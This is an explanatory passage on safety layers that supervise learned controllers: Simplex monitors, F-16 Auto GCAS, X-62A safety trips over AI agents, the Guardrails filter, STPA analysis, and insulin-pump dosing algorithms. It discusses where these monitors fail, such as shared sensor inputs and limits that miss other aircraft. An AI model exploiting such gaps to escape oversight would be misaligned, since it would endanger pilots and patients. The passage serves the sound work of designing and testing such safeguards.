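Simplex protects against bad commands because the AI module and the backup controller are so different. According to *GURU* (2026), using different designs is also the established defence in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. But a Simplex machine usually has this diversity only in its controllers. On the rover, the network and the monitor used the same three lidar distances. If the lidar had missed a wall, the network would have driven the rover toward it and the monitor would not have intervened. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

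Sharing a chip creates further common causes of failure. The hypervisor can stop a crash in Linux from reaching the safe domain, but neither domain can control the machine if the chip fails or loses power, and a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both. This may be acceptable for a small rover, which rolls to a stop, but it would not be for an aircraft. Sha proposes building the trusted controller directly into programmable hardware, where faults in an operating system cannot reach it.

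Some designers also apply Simplex to perception. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, a simpler obstacle detector backs up the learned one. Such backups become more important as machines start to use large general-purpose models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) keep Simplex as the layer that supervises these machines in operation, but they want the monitor to reason about objects and their relations as well as distances. Learned components have to supply that information, so their errors reach the monitor. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each perception component to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, so that the monitor can treat the missing information as a possible danger.

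## The F-16 test aircraft flown by AI: limits, automatic recovery and a safety pilot

The US Air Force uses a rule similar to Simplex in its F-16 fighters to protect pilots from their own mistakes and blackouts. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. On the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, an older safety system similarly takes control from AI agents, but hands it to a human pilot.

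### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

"Controlled flight into terrain" is the aviation term for flying a working aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to it, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out in a hard manoeuvre. Auto GCAS contains no learned component. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe its work in five steps:

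1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft over a digital terrain map.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and takes over when that path is about to touch the terrain. In Simplex terms, it checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the region from which a single-manoeuvre backup controller can still recover it.

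The height an F-16 needs to pull out of a dive depends on how steep the dive is, so a fixed minimum altitude would be a poor safeguard. At 250 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up, less about 1 g for the aircraft's own weight, bends its path into an arc with a radius of 250² / (4 × 9.8), or about 1,590 metres. An aircraft diving at angle θ then loses 1,590 × (1 − cos θ) metres before it levels out, which is 24 metres in a 10-degree dive and about 800 metres in a 60-degree dive. An alarm set at 300 metres would sound too late in the steeper dive and needlessly early in the shallower one.

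### Why six warning systems had made no difference

Engineers had already put six manual warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour "hadn't changed even though all these systems had been added". A 2005–06 Defense Department study found the same, according to Niedober and colleagues.

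The warnings failed partly because they relied on the pilot to respond. An unconscious pilot can't react to an alarm, and a disoriented one may misread it or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. The systems also tended to warn too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off. Automatic recovery doesn't need the pilot to respond, but activating too early is a more serious problem for it, because an unnecessary 5 g pull-up is far more disruptive than an unnecessary alarm.

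The designers therefore set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's only purpose. According to The FAA VAIL Project, the system does nothing if it can't be sure that the danger is real or that stepping in would help. Needless pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, or lead them to turn the system off and lose its protection.

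In 1997, a test team working with Sweden studied when pilots would consider an automatic recovery needless. Pilots flew toward terrain at various angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The team measured comfort as time, whereas earlier work had measured it as height above the ground. The threshold was nearly the same in all conditions. A recovery feels premature if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

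Auto GCAS has to start early enough to allow for errors in its map, sensors and model of the aircraft, but these allowances together must fit into those 1.5 seconds. Burns said her team designed the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. That is too short for a pilot to recover unaided, so nobody can approve the intervention first. The pilot sees converging chevrons on the display and hears a sound as a warning.

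### What the pilot can still override

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the early test team let them override Auto GCAS at any time. The team changed its mind after testing. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, recalls in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction sent the aircraft through its altitude floor. An override helps when the computer is wrong, but in this case the pilot using it may be disoriented.

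The version in service can recover the aircraft even if the pilot is unconscious, but pilots can still override or disable it, and they can pull harder than the computer does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have managed alone.

Most of the people who built and tested the system were comfortable with this much automation. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on a ten-step scale. Twelve chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did. In an earlier study, 65 percent of the test pilots chose the same level. These were specialists who had watched the system over many flights, so their answers don't show how a pilot new to it would feel.

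### Counting the pilots saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Tal Galaor, head of the company's Israeli division, said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

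Every "save" involves a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over the Nevada test range, in which the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground and the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it. Other cases are less clear, such as three incidents between 2016 and 2021 involving the F-22 fighter's simpler version of the system, which uses a preset altitude instead of a terrain map. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one as definite. Even so, the saves are unusually good evidence for a safety layer because they come from real emergencies over more than a decade instead of staged tests.

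### The layers of the X-62A

The X-62A first flew in 1992 as the NF-16D VISTA, a two-seat flying simulator that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it to teach students and to try out new flight-control software. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A in June 2021 (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*). An upgrade then under way replaced the simulation system and added an interface for autonomous programs, the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS) (MilitaryLeak, 2021).

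The AI agent, the top layer, receives the aircraft's state and decides how to manoeuvre. SACS, the layer below, passes information up to the agent and translates its commands for the flight controls. For example, it can convert a request for a certain load factor (the number of g the aircraft pulls) into a rate at which the nose should rise. The flight controls then work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The agent can leave these surfaces to the flight controls, just as the AI module of a humanoid robot can leave motor torques to a low-level controller.

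The "safety trips" that monitor this whole chain check more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of what such a system may monitor: airspeed, roll rate, load factor, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are stricter than those within which an F-16 can safely fly, so the pilot has room to recover after a trip.

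The pilot needs that room because the aircraft takes time to recover after a trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The safety pilot can also disconnect the AI at any moment without waiting for a trip. The agent thus has the most freedom to choose what the aircraft does, but its authority ranks below that of the automatic trips and the safety pilot.

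### The first AI flights, 2022–2023

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December, which used its own agents and others from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The work led to a mock dogfight between the AI and a human pilot in an ordinary F-16 in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

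If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered those 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot has little time to notice a bad turn at that range, so pilots have to prevent collisions earlier, by judging whether an attack is developing as planned.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak statistical evidence. Even if no pilot had stepped in on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of necessary interventions could still have been as high as 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the same program flew each time, and the teams kept changing it. The flights showed that AI agents could dogfight in a real aircraft, but the decision to allow the flights had to be justified by other evidence.

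### Why testers could rate the flights low risk

According to Gray, the school rated all these AI test flights "low risk", meaning they were no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. In the same interview, he called the agents "completely unproven robots". Both statements can be true because the rating covered the whole aircraft, including the safety trips and other layers that could overrule the agent.

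Engineers had proven the safety trips in the late 1990s, and the school had relied on them for more than two decades of experimental flying. The 2022 upgrade brought new computers and software, but the team did not change the trips, which Gray called "hugely important". If they had, the old evidence might not have applied. Because the trips stayed the same, the team could rewrite the software above them between flights without proving the aircraft safe again each time. A limit on roll rate works the same way whether the command comes from a student's experiment or a neural network.

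This argument has two weaknesses. First, an AI agent might approach the limits more often than earlier experiments did, or in stranger combinations, so the record from the 1990s may not cover everything it does. Second, the trips protect the aircraft mainly from its own motion. In the set-up that Hobbs and colleagues analyse, the trips don't check for other aircraft or for the edge of the test range, so an agent could stay within every limit and still hit the aircraft it was chasing. The low rating must therefore also have depended on the gradual build-up of the tests and on the pilots in both aircraft.

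### Intercepts with live sensor data in 2026

In April 2026 the school flew a series of tests called HAVE HEAT, in which the AI agent used live infrared sensor data to find and intercept another aircraft. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, all against a crewed T-38 jet, according to a Lockheed Martin count cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the agent manoeuvred the X-62A into tactical intercept positions by itself. In a separate project called Have Remy, an AI agent on the X-62A practised evading missiles, according to Army Recognition.

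Live sensor data introduce a kind of error that the safety trips cannot catch. If the sensor misjudges where the T-38 is, the agent may fly a gentle turn toward the wrong place. Preventing this requires rules about the world outside the aircraft. The school tested some in a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says the programme included safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators. This Air Force account gives no results for the rules. A research team had already published a detailed test of such limits on the same aircraft.

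### Changing a command instead of cutting it off

Auto GCAS and the safety trips both take over completely. This suits an emergency but would end a test flight every time the agent came near a boundary. A safety filter makes a smaller change and leaves the agent or pilot flying.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) for the safety margin that remains in state *x*. The margin is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if the margin shrinks no faster than α × *h* per second, the same condition that Matni and colleagues placed on their planning layer. Of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the request. Hobbs and colleagues write this as a small optimisation problem:

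minimise ‖requested command − *u*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0,

where *u* is the command that the aircraft carries out.

Suppose *h* is an aircraft's height above an altitude floor and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but at only 20 feet per second when it is 200 feet above. If the AI agent requests a descent of 60 feet per second, the filter allows it at 1,000 feet and reduces it to 20 feet per second at 200 feet.

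This example assumes that the aircraft can change its rate of descent instantly. A real aircraft needs time to pull up, and the pilot and airframe can withstand only so many g, so it can be above the floor but unable to avoid descending through it, like the cart close to the wall. Engineers therefore need a function *h* that accounts for all these limits, and such functions are very hard to find for a machine with many variables and limited commands.

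### The mathematics of Guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter, Guardrails, that works without finding that function in advance. The filter repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre and measures how much margin it would leave. The model has eight variables: three orientation angles, position north and east, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The filter controls two commands, roll rate and load factor.

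The method starts with the constraint set *C*, which contains every state that breaks no rule:

*C* = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}.

For an altitude floor, *h* is the height above the floor. If there are several rules, *h* is the smallest of their margins.

The designers then choose a backup manoeuvre, which for the F-16 is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. This turn leads away from a forbidden area without crossing a floor or ceiling. They also need a backup safe set, a smaller region inside *C* in which the aircraft can stay indefinitely under the backup manoeuvre. For the F-16, this set consists of the states in which the turn is complete. A function *h*_b measures the margin inside this set, as *h* does for *C*.

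Let φ(θ, *x*) be the state that the aircraft would reach θ seconds after starting the backup manoeuvre from state *x*, and let *T* be the length of the simulation. The margin that Guardrails uses is

*h*_I(*x*) = the smaller of *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)) and the lowest value of *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for θ from 0 to *T*.

The implicit safe set *S* contains the states in which *h*_I is zero or more. The backup manoeuvre breaks no rule and ends somewhere safe if it starts from any of these states. The set is "implicit" because nobody writes down its boundary, and the computer works out only whether the present state is inside it and by how much. If an aircraft is 3,000 feet above the floor but its simulated escape would take it down to 400 feet above the floor, *h*_I is at most 400.

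A geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross, shows how far *S* can differ from *C*. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is the speed. At 1.5 g the bank angle is 48 degrees, and at 200 metres per second the radius is about 3.6 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence must start this turn slightly more than 3.6 kilometres away, because it also needs time to roll into the bank. If it is any closer, it is outside *S*, although it has not yet broken a rule.

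### One blended command

Guardrails then mixes the requested command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × request + λ × backup.

The weight λ depends on the margin:

λ = e^(−β × max{0, *h*_I}).

The constant β sets how close to the boundary the aircraft gets before the backup begins to dominate. When the margin is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot or AI agent flies the aircraft. At the boundary, λ is exactly 1 and the backup has full control.

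Suppose the pilot asks for 6 g, the backup command is 1.5 g, and β × *h*_I is 0.1. Then λ = e^(−0.1) = 0.905, and the blended command is 0.095 × 6 + 0.905 × 1.5, or about 1.9 g. The same request gives very different results at other margins:

| β × *h*_I | Weight on the backup (λ) | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 5.8 g |
| 1 | 0.368 | 4.3 g |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.9 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 g |

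The safety proof concerns the last row. An aircraft can leave *S* only by crossing its boundary, and at the boundary it carries out the pure backup command, which by the definition of *S* keeps it inside. The proof requires only that the requested command doesn't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly, so it covers even foolish or hostile commands that meet this condition.

Blending needs less computation than the optimisation method, which has to calculate how the simulated escape would change with each of the aircraft's variables. But it is less selective, because the weight depends on where the aircraft is and how it is moving, not on what the pilot asks for. If the 6 g request in the example were an attempt to pull away from the floor, Guardrails would weaken it just as much as a dangerous one, whereas an optimising filter would leave a safe request unchanged.

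### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In most of the 14 test points they completed, the pilot tried to break the limits. To their knowledge, no one had used a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the limit by fractions of a g. In the model, the aircraft follows a command with a simple delay, but the real response is more complicated. The researchers count all 14 test points as successes, so a "success" can include small violations like this one. They suggest setting the cap slightly below the true limit or using a better model of the response.

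In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to dive through the floor, and the aircraft stayed within both limits. The weight λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ decreased quickly when he turned away from a limit. The filter's lack of selectivity therefore did little harm in this test. The floor was also a sensible place to test an unproven filter, since an aircraft that broke through it would still have been thousands of feet above the ground.

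The geofence test was harder for the filter because it had to coordinate roll and load factor. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the forbidden area, but with λ close to 1 the aircraft held its course. The last tests combined the fence with altitude and load limits. In one, the pilot flew away from the fence, regained control, and then turned back at a 75-degree bank with the nose down. Guardrails again stopped him at the fence, and it limited his pull-up from the altitude floor to 4 g.

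### A human pilot at the controls

In all of these flights, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the method as suitable for AI agents too, and the X-62A can carry them. However, these results are evidence about the filter and the aircraft, and only indirectly about AI.

A test pilot who tries to break the limits tests the filter hard, but a learned agent could behave differently near a limit. It can change its commands many times a second, and it might keep pushing against the filter in a way no human would sustain. If it trained without the filter, the aircraft would also respond differently than it did in training. Flights with an AI agent layered above Guardrails would show whether these differences matter.

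Singletary and colleagues report several limitations of Guardrails. It intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because λ rose and fell as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup or a steeper rise in λ would reduce the bouncing, but the pilot would lose control sooner, and the team decided that keeping the pilot's authority mattered more. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Guardrails had no rule to prevent that.

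The proof also applies only to the simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The researchers cite robots on which filters based on simple models worked well, but the overshoots are a small example of the effects that such a model can leave out. Singletary has a commercial interest in the method as chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

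### Have Leash: looking for dangers between the layers

The proofs and tests so far concern one layer at a time, but an accident can also happen when every layer works as designed and one relies on a wrong assumption about another. Hobbs and colleagues looked for such cases in a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network flies a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety filter keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside the test range. The safety trips monitor the wingman's own motion, and a safety pilot watches everything. A component called the control selector passes either the pilot's commands or the network's filtered commands to the aircraft.

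Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, which may occur even if no part breaks. Engineers draw every controller and every signal between them. For each signal they ask what would happen if it were missing, if it came in the wrong situation, if it came too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. They then write a requirement to prevent each dangerous case. These are some of the problems that Hobbs and colleagues found:

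| Problem | Possible result | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a speed in feet per second and the selector reads it as knots | The aircraft flies at the wrong speed | Both use the same units and format |
| The filter's calculation takes too long | The correction comes too late to prevent a collision | The filter finishes within part of its time slot |
| The lead aircraft reports the wrong position | The wingman avoids a place where the lead isn't | Both aircraft check that the report is plausible |
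| The crew switches the filter off, then on again when the aircraft are already too close | The filter fails to give a safe command | The interface warns the crew before a restart |
| The filter's commands stop arriving | The selector has nothing to pass on | The selector switches to the safety pilot |

The first problem would be easy to miss and could be severe. If a command of 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) were read as 500 knots, the commanded speed would rise by nearly 70 percent, to 844 feet per second. Testing the filter or the selector alone would probably reveal nothing wrong, because neither is faulty by itself.

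The protective layers can also interfere with each other. If the filter commands a sharp turn to avoid the lead aircraft, the turn may exceed a limit on load factor or roll rate. The safety trips would then disconnect both the network and the filter during the manoeuvre that was preventing a collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the trips' limits. This lets engineers add the filter without changing the existing trips.

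STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these problems is, and it can't show that the list is complete. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early-stage work. However, the analysis did change the design by showing that the crew needed more information from the network and the filter than the first diagram provided, and that the interface should check a new geofence before the filter accepts it.

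### Who has control?

Some of the most serious problems in the analysis arise when the pilot is mistaken about who has control. The safety trips can switch control from the network to the pilot, and they send the pilot a status signal showing whether they have done so. If the signal wrongly shows that the network is still flying, the pilot may not know to take over, and the aircraft could start to go out of control. If it wrongly shows that the pilot has control, the pilot may take over needlessly and spoil the test, or may be alarmed to try to take control and find that they can't. A missing signal could cause either mistake.

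In all these cases, even if the selector worked perfectly, the aircraft is in danger because two parties each think the other is flying, or both think they are. Defaulting to the pilot after a fault is sensible only if the pilot finds out at once. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the trips to report their status correctly and the selector to alert the pilot when a command is missing.

Blending makes the question harder to answer. With λ at 0.905, the stick still has some effect, but the pilot supplies less than a tenth of the command. A pilot who doesn't know λ could mistake the weak response for a fault in the aircraft. Test pilots with a briefing and an engineer in the back seat can cope with this, but a pilot in regular service would need a clear display of how much control they have.

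### The safety pilot as the last layer

Hobbs and colleagues leave some desirable rules to the safety pilot in Have Leash, who also responds to alarms, because these rules are too loosely defined for the filter to enforce. Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, for example, the wingman should stay behind it and no higher than it, so that the pilot can keep it in view. The wingman should also avoid lingering in the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines. Crossing the wash briefly may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control, so the pilot has to judge how long is safe.

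The network, the filter and the trips all use the state that the aircraft's sensors report, so one wrong reading could mislead all of them. The pilot can also look out of the window, which provides information independent of those sensors. The analysis therefore calls for the pilot to keep the lead aircraft in sight and to end the test if distracted. A safety pilot on a short, scripted test is better placed to do this than the operator of a self-driving test car, who may stop paying attention after hours of uneventful driving.

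But Hobbs and colleagues point out that the network could stay within every technical limit and still strain the pilot's body enough to impair their reactions. They list loss of consciousness from g-forces among the scenarios that could lead to an accident. If a violent turn triggers a safety trip and also makes the pilot black out, the trip gives control to someone who can't fly the aircraft. The proposed requirements are that safety pilots check their health before the flight, end the test early if they suspect they are impaired, and work with a filter that keeps manoeuvres within the limits of the human body. An automatic recovery system like Auto GCAS would protect an unconscious safety pilot from hitting the ground, but not from hitting the lead aircraft.

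## Insulin pumps: a sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm approved separately

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject or infuse it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little lets glucose climb and can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes acidic. An automated insulin pump sets doses day and night. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, it has to protect a user who may be unconscious, but the danger usually develops over minutes or hours instead of seconds.

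### How the loop chooses a dose

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A dosing algorithm predicts future glucose levels and sets an insulin dose, which the pump delivers under the skin. The algorithm corresponds to the AI module, although established algorithms generally calculate doses with equations instead of a neural network. The pump combines the low-level controller, the driver and the actuator.

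A simplified version of the calculation is:

dose = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose. Suppose the algorithm predicts 210 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110 and one unit lowers glucose by 50. The wearer needs 2 units. If 1.2 units from earlier doses are still working, the pump delivers 0.8. If the algorithm did not subtract the insulin still working, it would add a full correction before the earlier one had taken effect.

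If the result is negative, the algorithm can reduce or stop basal insulin, the steady background supply, but it can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, so it has to predict glucose well in advance. Tidepool Loop, a dosing app for the iPhone, predicts glucose up to six hours ahead, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of US device clearances.

Researchers usually judge these systems by "time in range", the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by 11.74 percentage points, or almost three hours a day. Most of today's systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to request insulin for meals.

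### Three device classes with obligations to one another

Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either cleared an insulin pump as a stand-alone device or approved it as part of a fixed system in the highest-risk class, as the FDA explained when it authorised the first interchangeable pump. Between March 2018 and December 2019, it created three moderate-risk classes, one each for the sensor, the pump and the dosing algorithm. Each class has "special controls", which are requirements that every device in the class must meet.

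| Device class | First device | What it must guarantee to the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Dexcom G6 | Readings within set error limits, no long gaps in the data, secure transmission |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | Accurate delivery of commanded doses, detection of blockages, a safe response to lost or faulty commands |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller (the dosing algorithm) | Tandem Control-IQ | Clinically tested doses, defined requirements for sensors and pumps, a safe response to lost or faulty data |

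The sensor has the most exact requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study to show, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 85 percent of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. Over the whole range, more than 87 percent must be within 20 percent of the laboratory value, so about one reading in eight may be further out. The rule forbids some especially dangerous errors outright. No reading in the study may be below 70 mg/dL when the matching blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70. The rule also limits errors in the direction of change, because an algorithm that extrapolates a trend will give too much insulin to someone whose glucose is falling while the sensor shows it rising.

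FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to keep working safely when it receives data outside the agreed limits. If the pump loses contact with the algorithm, it must maintain safe therapy, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate. It can reject a malformed command or one larger than it accepts, but it has no glucose reading of its own, so it cannot check whether the wearer needs the two units it has been told to deliver.

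The algorithm is therefore responsible for the dose. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the algorithm's intended users and a study showing that they can operate it safely. The algorithm may normally take readings only from sensors in the first class and send commands only to pumps in the second. It must log its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The pump keeps a similar record, so investigators can compare the two after an accident and work out which part failed.

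### Replacing one part

These rules let a manufacturer change one part without seeking approval for a whole new system. The maker of a new sensor can use a shorter review, called 510(k), to show that the sensor is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the special controls. The algorithm's clinical evidence still applies because it depends on a specification of sensor performance rather than a particular brand.

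Separately approved parts still need some review. The algorithm's maker needs a strategy for checking that connected devices meet its specification, and the label must name the exact combinations that people may use. Innolitics describes a clearance for SmartAdjust, the algorithm in Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump, in which the only change was an updated specification for compatible sensors. Insulet resubmitted the algorithm to the FDA, but its core and the evidence for it stayed the same. Adding a new group of users requires more review. The FDA reviewed a 13-week study of 289 people when it extended SmartAdjust to adults with type 2 diabetes.

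Dividing the safety case this way is workable, but a specification can omit something important. Two sensors might have the same share of readings within 20 percent, while one errs at random and the other reads low for hours at a time. An algorithm can average out random errors, but a persistent error will skew its doses. The sensor rule requires consistent accuracy throughout a sensor's life, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. When the FDA authorised the first stand-alone algorithm, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

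### The neural-network artificial pancreas

In 2024, researchers at the University of Virginia, led by Boris Kovatchev, reported a trial in which a neural network set the doses. They had developed an algorithm based on model predictive control, which simulates the effects of possible doses and chooses the best. This takes a lot of computing for a device the size of a pump, so they trained a network to do the same job. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes the comparison of the network with the original algorithm as a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant uses both.

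Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel and used the neural-network version and the original version of the dosing algorithm for 20 hours each, following their normal routines as closely as possible. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports 86 percent time in range with the network and 87 percent with the original, a difference of about 12 minutes in 20 hours. The network needed about one-sixth as much computation as the original.

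The crossover design makes this a fair comparison of average control, because each person was tested under both conditions. The trial provides only weak evidence about rare dangers. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in the network's 300 hours of use, the true rate could still be as high as one every 100 hours, at 95 percent confidence.

### Copying an algorithm and learning a new one

The trial is more reassuring than its size suggests because the network was a copy of an existing algorithm. Before anyone wears the device, engineers can run both on the same glucose readings and past doses, in millions of stored or simulated cases, and measure how far their outputs differ. If the two agree closely, much of the evidence for the original also supports the copy.

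*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review, reports such a check on a later version of the network, which researchers reduced from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. In stored data, 99 percent of its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. With the correction factor in the example above, 0.0317 units changes glucose by 1.6 mg/dL. If the pump doses every five minutes, the other 1 percent would be about three doses a day. Engineers should examine those individually, since one large error can matter more than many small ones.

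A network that learns its own dosing strategy has no existing algorithm to be compared with. It tries doses in simulation or on stored data and is scored on the glucose levels that follow. It may find a better strategy than people have designed, or one that works only in the simulator. A large departure from the usual dose could be an improvement or a mistake, and engineers can't tell which without testing the outcome.

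A network trained to copy a dosing algorithm also copies its mistakes. Even if the two agree closely on familiar data, they may still differ in unfamiliar situations, such as an illness absent from the data. Kovatchev also hopes the network will adapt to each user, saying that a network version "allows the algorithm to learn from the data of the person wearing the system". Once the network does this, it is no longer a copy, so comparing it with the original is no longer enough to assess it.

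### Trials without meal announcements

The follow-up trials automated more of the dosing. AIDANET, the Virginia team's later network-based system, is fully closed-loop, so the wearer doesn't have to announce meals. It detects from glucose readings that the wearer has eaten and delivers a priming dose, according to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET*.

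Detecting a meal late is better than missing it, but a false detection means giving insulin for food that nobody ate. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a different network working alongside a conventional algorithm. The network detected 83.3 percent of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6 percent of its detections were false. At that rate, about one in six automatic meal doses would be unnecessary, so the size of the dose matters as much as the accuracy of detection.

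*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a trial in which six adults used the miniature AIDANET network for a week at home and their usual treatment for another week. Time in range was 66.4 percent with AIDANET and 63.3 percent with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6 percent (23 minutes a day) with AIDANET and 0.9 percent (13 minutes a day) with usual care. With six people, either difference could be due to chance. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

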